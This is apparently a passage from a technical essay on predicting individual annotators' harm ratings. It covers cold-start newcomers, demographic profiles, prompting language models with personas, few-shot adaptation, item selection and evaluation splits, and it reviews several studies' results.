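Most profiles in these datasets are rare. The most common one in the offensiveness data, white women in their fifties with a college degree, covers 17 of 262 annotators. When occupation is included, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* counts 177 profiles among the 262, or about 1.5 people per profile. A new annotator who shares Dev's profile would get predictions based on Dev's ratings.

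The result doesn't prove that demographics are uninformative, because the datasets may have too few people to learn from. The break-even argument for ratings also works for groups, with people in place of ratings. Suppose that profiles account for a share *R* of the differences in severity between annotators. Using the average severity of the *m* training annotators who share Hana's profile beats using everyone's average only when

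$$m > \frac{1-R}{R}$$

even if each person's severity is known exactly. With *R* = 0.1, that takes at least ten people per profile. A model can get by with fewer if it learns separate effects for age, gender, race and education, but then it has to assume that these effects simply add up.

The confidence intervals also mainly reflect differences between training runs. With only 25 test annotators for safety, a different sample of people could give a somewhat different result.

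### Learned vectors can do worse than no vectors

Deng and colleagues found the same for annotator representations without demographics. They trained BERT-base on 70% of the annotators in each dataset and tested it on the other 30%. The table compares its accuracy on these new annotators and on known ones.

| | Text-only | Label shares | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement, known annotators | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
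| MD-Agreement, new annotators | 74.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Sentiment, known annotators | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Sentiment, new annotators | 43.9 | 37.0 | 40.8 |

For new annotators, the text-only model was best on four of the five datasets with many annotators and tied on the fifth. Deng and colleagues describe the loss from using their embeddings as minimal on most datasets. That description fits MD-Agreement, where the loss is about one point, but on the sentiment dataset, label shares went from a 16-point gain to a seven-point loss.

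The reversal probably happened because the vectors were so useful. A model that can use a vector to explain much of someone's ratings does not need to predict as well from the text alone, so it does worse with an uninformative vector than a model that never had one. Writing the annotator's ID into the text gave even worse results on MD-Agreement, with 67.3% accuracy on new annotators.

A developer can guard against this by replacing the annotator's vector with a shared "unknown annotator" vector in a random share of the training examples. This trains the model to predict ratings without the annotator's identity, and the shared vector can then be used for Hana. A simpler solution is to use a separate text-only model for anyone without ratings.

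### The case for profiles

Three other systems had lower reported errors when they used profiles. Fleisig and colleagues used the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, which includes a short survey of the annotators. The survey asked what kinds of online content they used, how technology affects people's lives, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic content, and whether they considered it a problem.

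Adding either demographics or survey answers lowered the text-only model's average error from 0.88 to 0.79 points, and adding both lowered it to 0.69. For annotators who belonged to the group that a comment targeted, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The text-only model is a fair baseline even though it learns average ratings, because with a squared-error loss and five ratings per comment, training on the average leads to the same predictions as training on the five separate ratings.

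*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses profiles to select annotators. Someone who wants a decision on a comment specifies the makeup of a jury, for example that half its members are women. The system fills the seats with annotators from the dataset who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and combines the predictions, then repeats this with many juries. Because the model has learned from every juror's ratings, the system avoids the problem of new annotators. It could still produce an estimate for Hana from a jury of people with her profile, but that would be a group average.

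The third system, from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, is a mixture of experts, a model with several small subnetworks. A gate selects two or three of them for each prediction, based on the text, a learned vector for the annotator and vectors for their demographics. On the toxicity data, the system had the lowest error in every demographic group. It also did well on offensiveness, but a fine-tuned Llama model did better on DICES-350, where demographics predict ratings only weakly.

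For newcomers, the value of these results depends on whether the test annotators were new and whether IDs alone would have done as well.

| Study | Were test annotators also in the training data? | Was there an ID-only model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fleisig and colleagues | Nearly all, if the comments were split at random | Yes, but IDs raised its error |
| Gordon and colleagues | Many, judging by the benefit of IDs | No |
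| *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* | 40% overlap on toxicity, 85–92% on four other datasets | Only with other architectures |

Fleisig and colleagues used 97,620 comments for training and 5,000 for testing. Each annotator rated 20 comments, so my guess is that a random split would leave the typical test annotator with about 17 ratings in the training data. The mixture-of-experts study reports a much lower overlap on the same data, so its split or its way of counting must differ.

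The evidence that jury learning's training and test annotators overlapped is indirect. Fleisig and colleagues report that its error was 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 when annotator IDs were added. An ID that never occurred in training can't lower the error, so many test annotators must have ratings in the training data. Only the 0.81 is relevant to someone like Hana, who has rated nothing.

In the study by Fleisig and colleagues, a full profile could also have identified the individual annotator. The dataset came without annotator IDs, so they gave each distinct set of survey and demographic answers its own number. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator.

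Their best evidence against this explanation is a model that received only three facts about each annotator: race, social media use and whether they think toxic posts are a problem. Its error was 0.79, the same as when it received full demographics. Three answers can't identify one person among more than 17,000, so the model seems to have learned something about groups.

But the errors of their other models suggest caution about the 0.09 gain. A model can ignore a useless input, so adding one should leave the error near the 0.88 of the text-only model. Yet adding only gender, education or political leaning raised it to about 1.0. If training alone can change the error by more than 0.1, repeated runs are needed to confirm the gain. The question about toxic posts gave the lowest error of any single input, 0.87, barely better than the text alone.

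Survey answers may therefore still help predict a new annotator's ratings, but the test that would show this is missing. It would use the annotator split to compare a text-only model with one that also receives a few survey answers that many people share.

### Prompting a language model with a profile

A developer can also skip training and prompt a language model to answer as someone with Hana's profile. Two 2026 studies tested this on offensiveness, and their results seem to conflict on whether it helps.

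In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy data from *Beyond Demographics*. For each text, they compared a model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings a demographic group gave. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and drops by 0.25 if all the probability is one step too high or too low.

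Without a profile, the models generally matched white and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile had almost no average effect on instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow instructions. But it improved the match for white annotators, men, and people with a college degree or only a high-school education, and worsened it for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with a graduate degree.

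The losses were largest on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.035 each for women and Asian annotators. For Black women it fell by 0.087, which is equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one step in the wrong direction.

The models exaggerated differences between groups, even where almost none existed. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

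Base models, which haven't had instruction training, matched every group better on average when given a profile. But they started from a worse match, and Occhipinti and colleagues found that much of the improvement on offensiveness came from correcting ratings that were too high for everyone.

The offensiveness data has fewer than nine ratings per comment, so one group's ratings of a comment may come from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with equal numbers of annotators and with a score that uses only the most likely rating. They scored predictions against the ratings of groups rather than individuals, but a profile that moves predictions away from a group's ratings is unlikely to bring them closer to a typical member's ratings.

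Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how annotator profiles affect predictions at three levels. They predicted whether each annotator would find a text offensive, then averaged the predictions within demographic groups and over everyone who rated the text. They tested nine prompted models and four trained ones on DICES, D3code and the offensiveness data from *Beyond Demographics*. One version of the task gave the model no profile, another gave it the profile, and a third gave it the profile and had it reason about how the annotator's background might affect their reaction.

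| Level and measure | Models | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, F1 (higher is better) | Prompted | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.426 |
| | Trained | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.351 |
| Group, squared error (lower is better) | Prompted | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| | Trained | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Item, squared error (lower is better) | Prompted | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
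| | Trained | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Profiles made little difference for individuals but a clearer difference for groups and items. Wang and colleagues explain that averaging reduces the personal noise in ratings but not systematic differences between groups. A small demographic effect is therefore easier to detect in averages, but no more useful for predicting one person.

Part of the item-level improvement may have nothing to do with demographics. Without a profile, the model receives the same input for every annotator of a text, and with the greedy decoding that Wang and colleagues describe (always choosing the most likely next word), it gives the same answer each time. Its estimated share of people who object is therefore either 0% or 100%. If the true share is 60%, the squared error is at least 0.16. Profiles that changed half of the answers at random would move the estimate to 50%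 and reduce the error to 0.01.

A fairer comparison uses the models' direct estimates of what share of a broad population would find the text offensive, which Wang and colleagues also collected. Without any profile, these estimates had a squared error per item of 0.065 for prompted models and 0.045 for trained ones. The best results from averaging individual predictions made with profiles were much worse, at 0.128 and 0.075 respectively.

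Profiles also reduced the error of the direct estimates. For prompted models, the error of single estimates fell from 0.067 to about 0.06. It fell more, from 0.065 to about 0.05, when the estimates made with different annotators' profiles were averaged, but averaging several estimates reduces error in any case.

This may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Occhipinti and colleagues used the full probabilities, which can express a 60–40 split without a profile, and found that profiles gave instruction-tuned models almost no benefit on average. Wang and colleagues report errors averaged over groups, which can hide losses for some groups. Neither study gives good reason to expect that adding Hana's profile to a prompt will improve the prediction for her.

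### What to output before the first rating

Until Hana has rated something, the system should output the estimated share of people who would rate the comment harmful. For the comment about voters, a text-only model trained on individual ratings would ideally predict 60%. The system should present this figure as an estimate of what people in general think, not of what Hana thinks.

When an application needs a yes-or-no decision, the threshold should depend on which mistake is worse. If showing Hana a comment she finds harmful is three times as bad as hiding one she doesn't, the system should hide any comment that has more than a 25% chance of being harmful to her. At 60%, it would hide this comment, which would be the wrong decision for about four newcomers in ten.

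This works only if the percentages are accurate, which a team can check on annotators held out of training. When the estimate for a comment is near 60%, about 60% of these annotators' ratings should be "harmful". Language models in particular may need correcting, because they tend to overestimate agreement. For 37% of texts, the models of Wang and colleagues, given no profile, estimated that fewer than 10% of people would object. The true share was that low for only 17% of texts.

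The group being averaged also has to resemble the service's users. Nearly half of the raters in the filtered DICES-350 are Gen Z, so the average rating may not suit a service with mostly older users. The team can weight each age group's ratings to match that group's share of the users. Using demographics to describe a population in this way is safer than using them to guess one person's opinions.

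A team that still wants to use profiles or survey answers should first show that this information improves on the text-only model's predictions for new annotators, and check the result separately for each group. The gain may be small, since Wang and colleagues estimate that no single demographic attribute explains more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text on D3code, 2.6% on the *Beyond Demographics* offensiveness data, or 1.7% on DICES.

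The offset model can convert these figures into an equivalent number of ratings. With the invented variances τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8, partial pooling removes 4% of the squared error after one rating from the annotator and 6.7% after two. The most informative attribute on D3code is then worth slightly less than two ratings from Hana, and the most informative one on DICES is worth less than half a rating. Several attributes together could be worth more, but two ratings take her less time than most demographic questionnaires and don't require her to disclose her race or religion.

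## Adapting to a new annotator from a few ratings

Suppose Hana now rates ten comments. This gives the system some evidence about her, though far too little to train a separate head. A common procedure has four steps:

1. Train a shared model on annotators who have each rated many items.
2. Ask the newcomer to rate a small set of items that other people have already rated.
3. Use these ratings to estimate a few numbers for the newcomer, such as an offset, or put the ratings in the prompt of a language model.
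4. Keep the prediction close to the group's when there are few ratings, and move it further away as the newcomer supplies more.

### Hana's ten ratings

The simplest version of step 3 estimates a single offset with partial pooling. Suppose people rate comments from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful), with the same variances as before (τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8).

| Comment | Group average | Hana | Difference |
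|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insult to a politician | 1.4 | 2 | +0.6 |
| 2. Insult to a party's voters | 2.2 | 3 | +0.8 |
| 3. Joke about a religion | 1.8 | 3 | +1.2 |
| 4. Ethnic slur | 3.3 | 4 | +0.7 |
| 5. Swearing at a referee | 0.9 | 2 | +1.1 |
| 6. Generalisation about immigrants | 2.4 | 4 | +1.6 |
| 7. Mockery of a singer's weight | 1.7 | 3 | +1.3 |
| 8. Veiled threat | 3.2 | 4 | +0.8 |
| 9. Sarcastic film review | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
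| 10. Complaint about an airline | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Eight of her ten ratings are harsher than the group's, but this could be luck. If an annotator of average severity is equally likely to rate each comment more harshly or more leniently than the group, they will rate at least eight of ten more harshly about 5% of the time.

The next table shows how the prediction for a new comment with a group average of 1.8 changes as her ratings arrive.

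| Ratings from Hana | Average difference | Weight on her ratings | Pooled offset | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.30 |

A service that hides comments it expects a user to rate 2 or higher would have shown Hana this comment before she rated anything and would hide it now. If offsets and noise are normally distributed, there is a 98% chance that she is stricter than average, but how much stricter is uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.97 steps. Averaged over many newcomers, ten ratings reduce the expected squared error from 1.00 to 0.86, and the minimum is 0.80.

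### Training the model further on the newcomer's ratings

A heavier version of step 3 continues training the model itself. Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, tested this in two stages. They first trained a model with per-annotator heads on all the ratings from a subset of the annotators. For each remaining annotator, they then started from that model and trained it on only 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the person's ratings.

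The researchers used HS-Brexit, the Moral Foundations Subjective Corpus and the Gab Hate Corpus. On average, the HS-Brexit annotators rated about 13% of the tweets as hate. The researchers collected the Moral Foundations corpus themselves. It has 2,000 Reddit posts, which 24 undergraduates at a private US university each labeled as moral or non-moral. The researchers kept only the 16 Gab Hate Corpus annotators with at least 1,000 ratings.

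The table gives F1 averaged over all annotators, both first-stage and new, with RoBERTa-Base as the encoder. "Balanced" means that a new annotator's ratings are split evenly between the two labels.

| | HS-Brexit | Moral posts | Gab Hate Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage annotators | 3 of 6 | 6 of 24 | 4 of 16 |
| Heads trained on everyone's full ratings | 43.1 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| 16 random ratings per newcomer | 42.2 | 79.5 | 45.5 |
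| 128 random ratings | 43.9 | 79.8 | 46.3 |
| 16 balanced ratings | 44.3 | 77.7 | 45.0 |
| 128 balanced ratings | 47.1 | 78.1 | 46.6 |

The two-stage method matched or beat full annotation with half of the budget on HS-Brexit and a quarter on the other two datasets. Golazizian and colleagues report that this held for all three of their base models, but in their results Llama-3 scored slightly lower on the moral posts with a quarter of the budget (71.1) than with all of it (71.3).

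The savings are also smaller than the budget shares suggest, because the shares leave out the cost of the newcomers' ratings. On HS-Brexit, counting 128 ratings from each of three newcomers raises the share from 50% to about 56%. Balanced selection costs much more. Golazizian and colleagues call it an oracle because it depends on knowing the newcomer's labels in advance. A newcomer who finds 13% of tweets hateful would have to rate about 500 to produce 64 "hate" labels, and paying for all of those ratings would raise the share to about 72%.

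Without the oracle, the evidence from HS-Brexit is weak. The 0.8-point gain from 128 random ratings is smaller than the variation between training runs. Sixteen random tweets contain, on average, only two that the newcomer finds hateful, and 11% of the time they contain none. The Gab result is more encouraging because random selection did about as well as balanced selection, and 16 ratings per newcomer were enough to match full annotation.

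The moral posts have a different problem, which is that beating the heads trained on all the ratings means little. Those heads scored an F1 of 77.6, while a model that always predicted "moral" could score as high as 77.8, because annotators chose "moral" 64% of the time. The F1 must be for the positive class alone, since a model that never predicted hate on HS-Brexit would already have a macro F1 of about 47.

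The first stage is necessary. When Golazizian and colleagues skipped it and trained a general language model directly on 16 random ratings, F1 was 23 points lower on HS-Brexit and 12 points lower on the moral posts. It is less clear how much the second stage adds, because they didn't report how well the first-stage model predicts new annotators' ratings without using any of them, which is the baseline for the adapted model.

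**Spread across annotators.** A good average can hide poor predictions for some people, so Golazizian and colleagues also measured the standard deviation of F1 across annotators. On HS-Brexit, it was 16.8 points for heads trained on half of everyone's ratings and 9.3 for the two-stage method with balanced ratings at the same nominal budget. F1 rose for three of the six annotators and stayed about the same for the others. With random ratings, the two-stage method's standard deviation was 13.1, close to the 13.0 for heads trained on the full data. On the moral posts, with a quarter of the budget, balanced ratings reduced it from 12.8 to 11.7, while random ratings raised it to 13.4. Most of the improvement in fairness therefore also depends on the oracle.

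They also checked whether the choice of first-stage annotators matters. On HS-Brexit, agreement among these annotators had no significant effect on predictions for new annotators. On the moral posts, a first group that disagreed more improved predictions, but only with balanced selection. They estimate that going from full agreement to full disagreement would raise F1 by 5.2 points. Starting with a varied group is reasonable, but it probably won't help much.

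Further training also requires the team to store weights for every annotator. Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, reduce the storage and training required, but *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) notes that both still grow with the number of annotators. The paper's adapters also need a long annotation history from each person, which a new annotator doesn't have.

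### Putting past ratings in the input

A model can instead take the newcomer's past ratings as input along with the comment to be rated. Nobody has to train or store anything for Hana, and each new rating can affect the next prediction immediately. With a language model, this is called in-context learning.

*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared three approaches on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. Each person in that dataset rated 20 comments from 0 to 4, so there are at most 19 past ratings from the same person for predicting any one rating.

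- **Neural collaborative filtering** learns an annotator embedding and combines it with the text in the output layers.
- **The embedding model** writes the annotator's past ratings, survey answers and demographics out as text, followed by the new comment. An OpenAI model turns the whole text into one vector, and a small trained network predicts the rating from it.
- **In-context learning** puts the same information in a prompt for Mistral or GPT-3.5.

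Collaborative filtering's lowest error was about 0.80 points, barely better than the fine-tuned baseline's 0.81. Learning a vector of hundreds of numbers from fewer than 20 ratings is difficult. The table shows the average errors of the other two approaches.

| Input | Mistral, prompted | GPT-3.5, prompted | Small embedding model | Large embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
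| Text and past ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Text, past ratings and survey answers | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| All of these and demographics | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The large embedding model had the lowest error, 0.61, which matched the earlier system by Gordon and colleagues. In three of the four models, survey answers were as useful as past ratings, and adding them to the ratings reduced the error by another 0.02 or 0.03. In the fourth, the large embedding model, survey answers raised the error from 0.66 to 0.69. The same increase appears on the validation data, so an unusual sample of test comments probably isn't the cause, but an unlucky training run could be. Past ratings were more useful than demographics in all four models.

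The prompted models, Mistral and GPT-3.5, tell us more about new annotators than the embedding model does, although the embedding model performed best. Jaggi and colleagues trained the embedding model's output network on 488,100 ratings, and unless they split the data by annotator, most people in the test data also had ratings in the training data. They didn't train Mistral or GPT-3.5 on any of these people's ratings, so the reduction of 0.05 or 0.06 from including past ratings should carry over to a new annotator who has rated about 20 comments.

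*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes a 2025 shared task in which newer language models did well, though its four tasks covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference rather than harm. The top two teams both put an annotator's past ratings in the prompt.

The winning entry, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), used Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. Sorensen and Choi first trained it on more than 40 other datasets to teach it to adapt to examples in a prompt, then trained it on the competition data. For each prediction, they included as many of the annotator's ratings as fitted into 3,000 tokens. The runner-up, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4o ten past ratings without further training.

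The table gives the percentage of wrong labels for irony and inference, and the average distance from the correct rating, as a percentage of the scale, for sarcasm and paraphrase.

| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 506 | 872 | 4 | 4 |
| Always the most frequent label | 31.6 | 23.9 | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o, 10 past ratings | 30.0 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
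| Trained Gemma, one past rating | 30.5 | 18.5 | 21.6 | 32.1 |
| Trained Gemma, about 16 to 35 past ratings | 28.9 | 15.6 | 11.9 | 27.0 |
| Untrained Gemma, same number of past ratings | 33.6 | 19.2 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

Irony detection is the task closest to harm classification, with yes-or-no labels from hundreds of crowd workers, and it showed the smallest gains. Increasing the number of past ratings from one to about 16 removed 1.6 errors per 100. The trained Gemma model was the only competition entry that did significantly better than always predicting the most frequent label. The untrained version did worse than this baseline, even with the same past ratings in the prompt.

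Demographics added little. Without them, the error rose by 0.6 points on irony and hardly changed on the other three tasks.

Every test annotator also appeared in the training data, and the Gemma model's sample prompt includes the annotator's ID, so some of the model's success may come from having trained on the same people. GPT-4o had no such training, so its result is better evidence about new annotators. However, Ignatev and colleagues chose its ten examples from a larger set of the annotator's ratings, about 120 on average for irony, while a new annotator would have only ten ratings in total.

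Ignatev and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the examples. One picks past items that are similar to the new text but not too similar to one another, and the other keeps the annotator's usual mix of labels. For GPT-4o, neither was consistently better. On irony, the error rate was 29.4% with similar items and 30.0% with the usual mix, while on sarcasm the usual mix did slightly better. The choice of language model mattered much more. With the same method, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had error rates of 37% to 40% on irony, well above the baseline. The researchers attribute this to weak support for some of the nine languages in that dataset.

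Models do pick up some of an annotator's habits from the prompt. In the paraphrase data, one annotator gave a rating of 0 much more often than the others, and the models imitated this without predicting 0 for the two annotators who rarely used it. But the models also often predicted unanimous agreement on texts that looked straightforward but divided people. A model with this tendency will miss an unusual annotator's dissent unless the examples make it obvious.

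Prompting does not guarantee that a model with only two or three examples will stay near the group's prediction. To keep it closer, a team can average the prompted prediction with that of a text-only model, using annotators held out of training to choose the weight for each number of ratings. This weight plays the same role as in partial pooling. A team also has reason to try cheaper models first, because in Lowmanstone and colleagues' preliminary experiments, prompting a language model cost too much and did no better than existing methods.

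Harm data for a proper test of adaptation to new annotators already exists. In the *PluriHarms* (2026) benchmark, 100 US annotators each rated all 150 harm-related prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. *PluriHarms* reports that personalised predictions were significantly more accurate than consensus-based ones. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) uses the same data to predict individual ratings from demographic and psychological profiles. Researchers could also use the data to simulate newcomers, by hiding all but ten of a person's ratings and predicting the rest.

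### Choosing which comments to ask about

A new annotator will rate only a few comments, so the choice of comments could make a large difference. In *PALS*, Kanclerz and colleagues compared choosing comments at random with choosing them by each of five measures, starting with the comments that scored highest.

- **Controversy** is the entropy of the existing ratings, $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, where *p* is the share of raters who flagged the comment. It is 0 if everyone agreed and 1 if they split evenly.
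- **Var Ratio** is the share of raters who didn't choose the most common label. A 3–1 split scores 1/4 and a 2–2 split scores 1/2.
- **Ratio Distance** is the share who flagged the comment minus the average share for comments this person has already rated. It favors comments that more people find harmful.
- **Stranger Count** is the number of the comment's raters who have no other comment in common with this person.
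- **Average Minimal Conformity** looks at the comment's raters instead of the comment. For each rater, it takes the label on which they side with the majority least often and records how often they do so. It then averages these figures over the raters.

The table shows F1 for the positive class after adding four ratings per person, except in the last row, which uses 14 randomly selected ratings.

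| Selection | Aggression | Toxicity | Unhealthy Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversy | 61.9 | 59.7 | 27.8 |
| Var Ratio | 62.4 | 58.6 | 15.9 |
| Ratio Distance | 57.0 | 57.6 | 19.8 |
| Stranger Count | 57.7 | 54.9 | 20.0 |
| Average Minimal Conformity | 58.7 | 56.8 | 23.0 |
| Random | 57.8 | 57.1 | 20.8 |
| Random, 14 ratings | 60.9 | 58.6 | 27.3 |

On all three datasets, ratings of four controversial comments per person worked at least as well as ratings of 14 random ones. The advantage lasted as ratings accumulated. With 14 ratings per person, controversial comments gave an F1 of 35.0 on Unhealthy Conversations, compared with 27.3 for random ones.

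There is good reason to expect some benefit. In the Rasch model, the information a comment provides about an annotator's severity is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a flag. A comment that half of people flag therefore provides nearly three times as much information as one that a tenth flag.

But the F1 scores probably overstate how much the model learns about each person from the ratings. *PALS* has no text-only model for comparison, and contested comments supply many more "harmful" labels than random ones. These extra labels alone can improve a text model's F1 on a rare class, even if the model has no information about the annotators.

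Controversy and Var Ratio, the two best-known measures, rank comments with yes-or-no ratings in exactly the same order, because both depend only on the size of the minority. Their scores on toxicity still differ by about a point. The handling of ties and variation between runs must account for this difference, so gaps of this size between measures mean little. The 12-point gap on Unhealthy Conversations probably comes from how the measures combine that dataset's eight labels.

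Golazizian and colleagues also tried selecting the items that first-stage annotators disagreed about most, and found much smaller benefits. On HS-Brexit, F1 was 42.1 with 16 ratings per newcomer, compared with 42.2 for random selection, and 45.0 with 128 ratings, compared with 43.9. On the moral posts, this method scored about a point lower than random selection with either number of ratings. So contested comments may well be more informative than clear ones, but the threefold saving in *PALS* is unlikely to hold everywhere.

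Ten borderline comments are a bad choice for estimating a new annotator's severity because they can bias the estimate in two ways. First, a severe annotator differs from the group by more percentage points on borderline comments than on mild ones. Suppose Hana's true offset is one unit of log-odds. On a comment that half of people flag, her chance of flagging it is 73%, 23 points above the group's. On a mild comment that 5% of people flag, her chance is 13%, only eight points above. If the team adds 23 points to every prediction, it will give her a 28% chance of flagging the mild comment, more than twice the true figure. Estimating the offset in log-odds, as the Rasch model does, avoids this error. Second, comparing her flagging rate on the borderline comments with other people's overall rates exaggerates her severity further, because their rates include many mild comments.

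The other bias comes from choosing comments based on only a few ratings each. Suppose nine tenths of the comments in a corpus are mild, and 10% of people would flag each of them, while 50% would flag each of the rest. Mild comments are so common that they would make up more than half of the comments on which four raters split 2–2. An average newcomer would flag only about 28% of the comments chosen for a 2–2 split, and would seem lenient if we expected 50%. The solution is to choose the newcomer's comments from a small reference set that many people have rated, like the 70 reference comments in Measuring Hate Speech.

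A sensible set of ten comments to rate would include six contested comments on different topics, two that almost everyone finds harmful and two that almost nobody does. The four clear comments are included to detect carelessness and provide little information about the annotator's severity.

### Careless ratings and narrow differences

Someone who clicks at random flags half of all comments. If other people flag 13%, the random clicker looks extremely severe. Partial pooling gives no protection, because it gives a person's ratings more weight the more of them there are. Random clicking is especially hard to notice on contested comments, where even attentive people agree only about half the time. Kanclerz and colleagues didn't analyse annotators' mistakes, so some of the disagreement their measures select for may be error.

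Clear comments help to identify annotators who click at random. An attentive annotator who agrees with the group on 95% of clear comments will disagree with it on two or more out of four only 1.4% of the time, compared with 69% for a random clicker. If someone fails this check, it is better to collect more ratings and keep using the group's prediction than to exclude them, because a few people really do find nearly everything acceptable. Asking about the same comment again a week later helps to distinguish these people from random clickers, though even careful people sometimes change their answers.

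Hana's ratings don't look careless. She gave her three 4s to the three comments the group rated most harmful and her two 0s to the two it rated least harmful. Random ratings would rarely follow the group's order so closely.

We can't tell from her ratings whether she is stricter about everything or mainly about some targets. The largest difference in the table, +1.6, is for the comment about immigrants. Her average difference on the other nine is 0.6, so she seems a full step stricter about immigrants than about other topics. But with a noise variance of 0.8, the standard error of that gap is 0.94, so one comment isn't enough to tell whether she is especially strict about immigrants or the gap is just noise.

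The mistake can cause large prediction errors. Another newcomer might be one step stricter than the group about immigrants and average about everything else. If two of their ten comments concern immigrants, their average difference will be about 0.2, and partial pooling will reduce it to an offset of 0.14. This person will look almost typical, but predictions will be 0.86 too low for comments about immigrants and 0.14 too high for everything else.

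The team would need about 25ratings, split evenly between comments about immigrants and other comments, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-step gap of this kind. If only one comment in five concerned immigrants, the team would need about 40. Both figures assume that the team decided in advance to look at immigrants. Checking eight target groups at once would take many more ratings, and some of the gaps it found would be false alarms.

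A second round of questions can be more selective than the first. Hana's rating of comment 6 is a reason to ask her to rate several more comments about immigrants, along with comments of similar severity about other groups. Until she has rated them, the model should apply the same offset of 0.50 to every comment.

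## Testing whether the model really beats the majority

A team that has trained a per-annotator model and planned for newcomers like Hana still has to check that the model predicts individuals better than simpler models do. The model can easily look better than it is because of how the team split the data, which baselines it ran, or luck with the few test ratings each person has.

### Splitting the data

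The split should match what the model will be used for.

| Use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Known annotators, new comments | Whole items, with every rating of them |
| New annotators without ratings, new comments | Some annotators and some items, testing only where both are new |
| New annotators who have rated ten comments | The same, but the model also gets ten of each newcomer's ratings of training items |
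| Missing ratings of comments that other people have rated | Single ratings |

Holding out both annotators and items leaves few ratings for testing the model on new annotators and new items together. If a team holds out 21 of the 104 annotators and 70 of the 350 conversations in the filtered DICES-350, only 1,470 of the 36,400 ratings come from new annotators on new conversations. The same split can also test the model on known annotators, using the other 83 annotators' 5,810 ratings of those 70 conversations.

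Unless the task is to fill in missing ratings, the training data should contain no ratings of test items. The split that Lowmanstone and colleagues used doesn't meet this condition. Other people's ratings of a comment reveal a lot about its item mean, which a model has to estimate when the comment is new. Errors in that estimate raise the break-even point, so a test with this leak makes a personal model look worthwhile with fewer ratings than it needs.

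Copies of a text cause the same leak when they fall on both sides of the split. Lowmanstone and colleagues merged duplicate texts before splitting, and a team should also keep near-identical copies on the same side. It should compute majority labels, label shares and disagreement scores from training ratings only.

### Baselines and groups of annotators

The team should run four models on the same encoder and split: a majority-label model, a text-only model, an offset-only model and the full model. Suppose they score 70, 73, 76 and 76.5 on individual ratings. Of the full model's 6.5-point gain over the majority-label model, three points come from training on unmerged ratings, three from modeling each annotator's severity, and half a point from everything else the model has learned about annotators.

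An overall score can also hide large differences between items. On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues' majority-label model was about 80% accurate on posts whose raters agreed and 22 points less accurate on disputed ones. The gap was 28 points for their averaged per-annotator heads. If half of the test posts were disputed, roughly as in the training data, both models would be about 69% accurate overall. These scores measure agreement with the majority label, but scores on individual ratings can also hide such differences.

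For annotators, the team should report results by number of training ratings and by how often each person disagrees with others. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) did this for an annotator-embedding model that predicts how people think two pieces of text are related. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between prolific and less prolific workers, but it was notably worse for workers who often disagreed with the majority. The model also struggled to reproduce two annotators' clear preference for the label "no relation". An offset should capture such a preference easily, so the offset-only model is worth including.

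Almost any model predicts dissenters less accurately than other annotators, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether personal modelling helps them. Each group's gain over the text-only model is more useful, reported with the number of annotators in the group. The team should choose the group boundaries before looking at the results.

### The annotator's own vote

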